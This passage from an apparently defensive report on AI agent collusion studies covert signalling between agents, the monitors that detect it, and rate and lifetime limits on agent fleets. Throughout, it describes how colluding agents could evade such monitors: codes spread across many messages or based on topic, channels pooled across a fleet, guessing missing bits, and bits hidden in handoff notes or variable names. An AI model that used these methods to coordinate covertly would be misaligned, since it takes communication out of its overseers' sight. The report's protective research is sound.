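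Pandey and colleagues had more success restricting the messages than monitoring them. Software kept only the destination from each message and replaced the text with one of 17 fixed strings. The receiver still made the same routing decisions but could no longer guess the private bit better than chance. They calculate that at most about 0.028 bits per message could remain at the observed error rate, or 14 bits over 500 independent messages. To leak more, the sender would have to misroute more reports, which an operator can count. This only works for jobs that don't need free text.

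Monitors can also look for a code in what the receiver does. Denamganaï (2026) tested this in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, using a simulated market run with DeepSeek's V4 Flash model. One seller used the first letter of its messages, S or L, to tell another seller, its partner, whether to hold or lower its price. The test replayed the partner's saved prompts after rewording the message without changing its meaning. It then did the same with an outsider, a new copy of the model without the partner's private instructions or notes.

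Rewording an innocent message should affect both copies about equally, but rewording a message that carries a code in its wording should affect the partner much more. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum), the gap between their reactions was 0.59 when the sellers used the code, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.41 to 0.75. The gap was close to zero when they did not, including in markets where the two sellers shared their profits or one openly stated its plans.

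Monitors that only read the messages did badly in the same markets. A monitor that saw only one seller's messages flagged none of the 50 markets for collusion. Another that saw every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets where nobody was colluding, because the honest sellers talked openly about minimum prices.

The code in this market carried one bit an hour, the same rate as in the running example, and each of Denamganaï's estimates used 40 replayed hours from ten markets. But each bit depended entirely on one letter, so a single rewording could change the partner's decision. If agents spread a bit over dozens of messages, rewording one message would have much less effect, and the operator would need many more replays.

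The test would also miss a code based on the choice of topic, since rewording doesn't change the topic. A code that every copy of the model already knows would be harder to detect, because the outsider would react to it too. Denamganaï used a scripted sender and agents that didn't try to evade the test, so the result shows that the method can work, but not that it would catch capable agents that expect it.

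*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion* describes two detectors that use different evidence. Colosseum infers collusion from how far agents' choices depart from what would otherwise serve their goals, and Audit the Whisper looks for statistical links between agents' outputs across repeated runs. Colosseum will probably work less well when a slow signal barely changes the outcome than when collusion visibly distorts it. Neither detector has been tested on agents that freely switch between kinds of code.

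A detector tested on a benchmark called NARCBench reads the models' internal activity rather than their messages. This is possible for an operator who runs all the agents, but not for a company that can't see inside another company's models. The limits on outside monitoring don't apply to this detector, because two messages that look equally innocent may come from different internal activity.

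## A worked budget for many agents at once

An operator who runs hundreds of agents needs the rate limits to hold for all of them at once. This is harder than you would expect from the calculations for one pair, because agents can combine information from many slow channels, and a plan that fails for almost every pair may still work for a few.

### What the cap applies to

A fleet of 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in the Hugging Face incident, contains

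1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs.

If the operator limits the channel between each pair to one bit per hour, the whole fleet can still pass 719,400 bits per hour. That is about 200 bits per second, twice the rate that the Orange Book classed as high. The table compares this with other ways of applying the same cap.

| What may carry at most 1 bit per hour | Most the fleet can send per hour | Most one agent can receive per hour |
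|---|---|---|
| Each pair's channel | 719,400 bits | 1,199 bits |
| Everything one agent writes | 1,200 bits | 1,199 bits |
| Everything one agent writes, and everything it reads | 1,200 bits | 1 bit |
| Everything the fleet writes | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The right cap depends partly on how many agents know the secret. Suppose only one agent knows a 64-bit password. If the operator caps each channel separately at one bit per hour, that agent can send a different bit to each of 64 helpers in the first hour, and the helpers can pass all 64 bits to the receiver in the second. Capping the agent's total output at one bit per hour prevents this, because the agent then needs 64 hours however many helpers it has. But if 64 agents know the password, each can send a different bit, and the receiver has all of it within an hour. To stop that, the operator has to cap what the receiver reads or what the fleet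 writes in total.

The National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide, one of the US government manuals known as the Rainbow Books, recommends adding up the rates of parallel channels to estimate their combined effect. The Orange Book neither requires nor recommends this step, so a system could meet the Orange Book's thresholds on every channel and still leak quickly overall.

For 64-bit keys that stay valid for an eight-hour session, the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, or about 7 bits per hour. This is close to the limit worked out earlier for a 64-bit scheme. If the fleet's 719,400 channels shared the guide's limit equally, each could carry only about one bit every 11 years. Nobody could measure such a rate, so an operator would have to limit the total some other way.

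Pooling also weakens the protection from noise. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, describe a channel so noisy that it leaks a millionth of a bit per second, so a spy would expect to wait almost twelve days for the answer to one yes-or-no question. They argue that such channels only delay a leak, unless the secret expires first. If 1,199 agents all knew the answer and each had a channel like this to the same receiver, the wait would fall to about 14 minutes, provided the errors on different channels were independent. The fleet could therefore leak a secret that expires after a day, although a single sender would be too slow.

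An operator can also split the fleet into groups that share nothing. If 1,200 agents work in 100 groups of 12, only 6,600 pairs can communicate, and each agent has 11 possible partners instead of 1,199. Proctor and Neumann describe a similar arrangement for classified data, with separate, unconnected hardware for each level of secrecy. It has no covert channels between levels, but people have to move data between the machines by hand. Proctor and Neumann expect this to be too slow, expensive or error-prone for many uses.

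### Why reading needs a limit too

Suppose each of the 1,200 agents may write one bit per hour to a shared store and read everything in it. After a day the store holds 28,800 bits. Each agent has written only 24 of them but can read the rest, so the limit on writing hardly restricts what any one agent can learn.

Computer scientists model this kind of store as a blackboard. In the standard version, used in *Average-Case Communication Complexity of Statistical Problems* (2021), every player sees every message and only the bits that players write count towards the total. Since reading adds nothing to the total, a blackboard can save a group a great deal of communication.

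For example, suppose 1,200 agents want to know whether any of the next 100 hours would suit all of them, and each knows only its own schedule. On a blackboard, one note naming an agent who can't make it rules out an hour for everyone. Naming one of 1,200 agents takes about 10 bits, so about 1,000 bits are enough for all 100 hours.

Without a blackboard, each agent has to hear from others over private channels. *Tight Bounds for Set Disjointness in the Message Passing Model* (Braverman, Ellen and colleagues, 2013) proves that total communication must then grow in proportion to the number of hours multiplied by the number of agents. That suggests a total on the order of 120,000 bits, though the proof doesn't specify the constant factor, so the true figure could be smaller. The paper finds the same growth for a group dividing a list of tasks among members who can each do only some of them.

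Braverman and colleagues also show that agents can't avoid this by using a coordinator. If all the agents send their schedules to one agent, the others learn almost nothing, but the coordinator has to read everything. If the coordinator asks the agents one at a time, it may learn little, but the others learn more from its questions. In any method that uses private channels, a fixed share of the agents must each learn or reveal an amount of information proportional to the number of hours. Agents limited to reading and writing 24 bits each in a lifetime could therefore fail at a large enough problem of this kind, even with 1,199 partners.

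A limit on reading can be fairly simple to set up. A package cache could respond only to requests for an exact name, without listing its contents. If agents can create names but can't change what the packages contain, an agent learns at most one bit from each request, which is whether that name exists. Ten requests an hour for names outside an approved list would then reveal at most ten bits an hour.

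The limit on reading has to cover programs as well as agents. Suppose hundreds of agents each leave a fragment of a program in a shared store, and a short script joins the fragments and runs the result. No agent has read more than its allowance, but the whole program still runs. A limit on reading therefore works best against schemes in which one agent must read the complete message before it can act.

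### Guessing the missing bits

The number of pairs matters even if they can't pool anything. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 separate pairs like the one in the earlier example, which is replaced every 24 hours. Each pair has 16 useful bits per lifetime after using 8 for set-up, and nothing carries over from one day to the next.

Agents can guess bits they haven't received, so a scheme that needs more than 16 bits can sometimes succeed even though the condition for a single pair implies that it should fail. If they lack *d* bits, a guess is right about once in 2ᵈ tries. The table assumes that each pair makes one guess in its lifetime.

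| Bits the scheme needs | Bits missing | How often a pair succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | All 1,000 pairs on the first day |
| 20 | 4 | About 62 pairs a day |
| 26 | 10 | About one pair a day |
| 32 | 16 | One pair in about 66 days |
| 40 | 24 | One pair in about 46 years |
| 64 | 48 | One pair in about 2.8 × 10¹¹ days, or 770 million years |

A shortfall of a few bits therefore does not stop a large fleet. Each extra missing bit halves the number of pairs that succeed by luck, so the fleet needs twice as many pairs to make up for it. A shortfall of 48 bits still gives excellent protection.

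An operator can use this to choose a safety margin. If the fleet will make N guesses in total, and the operator accepts a probability of at most ε that any of them succeeds, the shortfall has to be at least

d = log₂(N / ε) bits.

With 1,000 pairs a day for a year, N is 365,000. To keep the chance of any success to one in 1,000, the shortfall has to be about 29 bits. A cautious operator who assumes that agents need no set-up has to allow for another 24 bits through the channel, for a total of 53. The 64-bit scheme still fails, but only if no more than 11 bits of its progress can survive a reset. That limit was just under 40 bits for a single pair with no allowance for guessing.

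These figures depend on the missing bits being evenly random. A well-made key meets that condition, but a value that an agent or a person chose often doesn't. Aharon and colleagues give the example of two people who win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random choices would match once in 100 tries, but people often pick 1, 50 or 100. If both chose evenly among those three, they would match once in three tries, which is equivalent to missing 1.6 bits instead of 6.6.

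When the researchers asked models to pick an answer, without mentioning a partner, the models matched each other more often than people did. A password or file name that one model makes up may therefore be much easier for another model to guess than its length suggests.

The average amount of information in a secret can also overstate how hard the secret is to guess. Suppose half of all services keep a default password and the other half use a random 64-bit one. Identifying the password takes about 33 bits on average, 17 more than a pair of agents with 16 bits has, yet an agent that has received nothing can try the default and succeed half the time. The operator should therefore base *d* on how likely the agents' best guess is to be right, given everything they already know.

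The number of guesses also matters. *Guesswork with Quantum Side Information* (2020) treats the number of guesses a login page allows as the practical test of a password's strength, and notes that the best strategy is to try the most likely values first. If each pair in the example could make 16 guesses instead of one, all 1,000 pairs would complete the 20-bit scheme every day.

### What one noticed failure changes

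The table of lucky pairs also assumes that failed guesses cost nothing and that nobody notices them. Suppose instead that the operator notices each failure with probability v, and stops the whole scheme as soon as it notices one. If the pairs guess one after another and each guess is right with probability p, the chance that some pair succeeds before the operator steps in is

p / (p + (1 − p)v).

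| Chance of noticing a failed guess | Chance of success with 4 bits missing | Chance of success with 10 bits missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 87% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 40% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 6.3% | 0.1% |

If every failure is visible, the 20-bit scheme goes from about 62 successes a day to a one-in-16 chance of ever succeeding. An operator who notices only one failure in ten still cuts the chance of any success to 40 per cent. With ten bits missing, noticing one failure in 100 stops the scheme more than nine times out of ten.

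Failures may also deter agents that want to avoid exposure. With four bits missing, a guess is worth making only if the agents would gain more than 15 times as much from success as they would lose from a visible failure.

This protection depends on a quick response that covers the whole fleet. If all 1,000 pairs guess within the same minute, about 62 succeed before anyone can react. Stopping only the pair that failed doesn't help much, because the other 999 can still guess. The operator has to change the secret, lock the service or pause every agent that might be involved. The operator must also be able to tell a failed guess from an honest mistake, or false alarms will make them reluctant to take such drastic steps.

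Watching for failures adds nothing against the one-bit scheme, because every pair receives the whole message and has no need to guess.

### Which limits help most

The number of useful bits in a lifetime is C × L − S, so a modest change in C, L or S can have a large effect. The next table shows how each change affects a 20-bit scheme, starting from the same 1,000 pairs and again assuming one unnoticed guess per pair.

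| Change | Useful bits per lifetime | Success of a 20-bit scheme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | About 62 pairs a day |
| Halve the rate to 0.5 bits per hour | 4 | One pair in about 66 days |
| Halve lifetimes to 12 hours | 4 | One pair in about 33 days |
| Double the set-up to 16 bits | 8 | One pair in about 4 days |
| Run half as many pairs | 16 | About 31 pairs a day |
| Let 4 bits survive each reset | 20, including those 4 | Every pair from the second day |

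Halving the rate cuts the useful bits by three quarters, from 16 to 4, because the agents still need 8 bits for set-up. Losing those 12 bits makes a lucky guess 4,096 times less likely. If the agents needed no set-up, halving the rate would leave 12 useful bits, and about four pairs a day would still succeed.

Halving the lifetime removes just as many bits but doubles the number of pairs that guess each day. Running fewer pairs helps least, because it reduces the number of guesses without making any of them less likely to succeed.

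The last row shows how easily carry-over undoes the other limits. A successor that inherits four bits needs only 16 more, which its own channel can deliver. So little information is hard to keep out of a handover, and the operator has good reasons to let much more through.

### What rotation costs the operator

Short lifetimes interrupt honest work too. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured how much effort a new coding agent spends rediscovering what its predecessor knew. The study used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that check the solutions. An open model from the Qwen family started each task, and the researchers saved its work at up to three points: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test.

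This gave 181 handoff points. At each one, a successor received the same files and task description, with one of four kinds of information about the earlier work:

- nothing beyond the files;
- a free-form summary;
- structured notes with fixed headings;
- the predecessor's full log.

KC and Budathoki repeated this with three successor models, for 724 runs each. They counted *events*, meaning the model's actions and the results its tools returned.

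| Successor | Files only | Summary | Structured notes | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: median events | 99 | 53 | 55 | 41 |
| Qwen: tasks solved | 46.4% | 51.4% | 50.8% | 52.5% |
| Gemma: median events | 49 | 33 | 39 | 21 |
| Gemma: tasks solved | 42.5% | 44.2% | 43.6% | 49.2% |
| Devstral: median events | 175 | 123 | 125 | 73 |
| Devstral: tasks solved | 34.3% | 43.6% | 44.8% | 49.2% |

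Notes mainly saved effort. Both kinds reduced the median number of events by 20 to 46 per cent, and the full log reduced it by 57 to 59 per cent. Notes also clearly helped Devstral solve more tasks, but the improvements for Qwen and Gemma were small enough to be due to chance.

Without notes, the unfinished code seems to have saved the next agent very little work. Qwen's median run took 107 events as the first agent and 99 as a successor that inherited only the files. The comparison is rough, because a task with several handoff points counts more than once among the successors. But it suggests that when an operator rotates agents without notes, the new agent may repeat much of the previous agent's work.

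The loss was greatest after a failed test, when, with only the files, Qwen needed a median of 122 events and Devstral 191. The files show that the predecessor changed something, but not which test failed or why the change seemed likely to fix it.

These results give a rough idea of how much working time agents would lose if their lifetimes were shorter. Qwen took 46 more events when it inherited only the files than when it also got a summary. If an agent produces 500 events in eight hours, relearning what the summary contained would take up about 9 per cent of an eight-hour lifetime, 18 per cent of a four-hour lifetime and 74 per cent of a one-hour lifetime. These shares could be higher for larger projects, since a new agent would have more to rediscover.

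The operator can avoid most of this cost by allowing notes, but notes also raise the carry-over. In the *Handoff Debt* experiments, the median successor's first prompt was about 2,600 characters longer with a summary than with the files alone. At about four characters per token and the earlier estimate of three hidden bits per token, the extra text could hide nearly 2,000 bits, while the safety margin for 1,000 pairs allowed only 11.

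The full log was the most useful handover for most purposes, and it added about 80,000 characters. Much of a log is tool output, which an agent can't word freely, so a log probably has less hidden capacity per character than a summary. But the agent chooses which commands to run and in what order, and the log preserves those choices. Richer notes therefore help the next agent continue a hidden scheme as well as honest work.

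Passing on only the files doesn't eliminate the carry-over either, because one variable name chosen from 16 equally good ones can hide the four bits missing from the 20-bit scheme.

The structured notes may allow a compromise. Software filled in some fields directly from the records, such as which files had changed and the last test the predecessor had run, with its result. A model wrote the others, including its understanding of the problem and its advice on what to do next. An operator could keep only the fields filled in by software, which would give the agent much less freedom over what its successor reads.

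KC and Budathoki didn't test notes with only the software-filled fields, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain. Their examples suggest the missing details could matter. In one task, the structured notes left it unclear whether the predecessor's change had passed its tests, and the successor failed where successors with a summary or a full log succeeded. The remaining fields could also carry some hidden bits, because an agent can choose which test to run last.

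Notes can also mislead an honest successor. The researchers told every successor to check the notes rather than treat them as fact, but some still trusted a predecessor's mistaken explanation and continued in the wrong direction. A colluding agent could use the same weakness to get a successor to work for the scheme without knowing about it.

When a job fits within one agent's lifetime, the operator does not have to choose between useful notes and low carry-over. The tasks in the study came from difficulty levels of 15 minutes to four hours, so agents with eight-hour lifetimes could often finish similar work without a handover. If a job lasts several days, the operator has to accept repeated work, longer lifetimes or notes that can carry far more than 11 bits.
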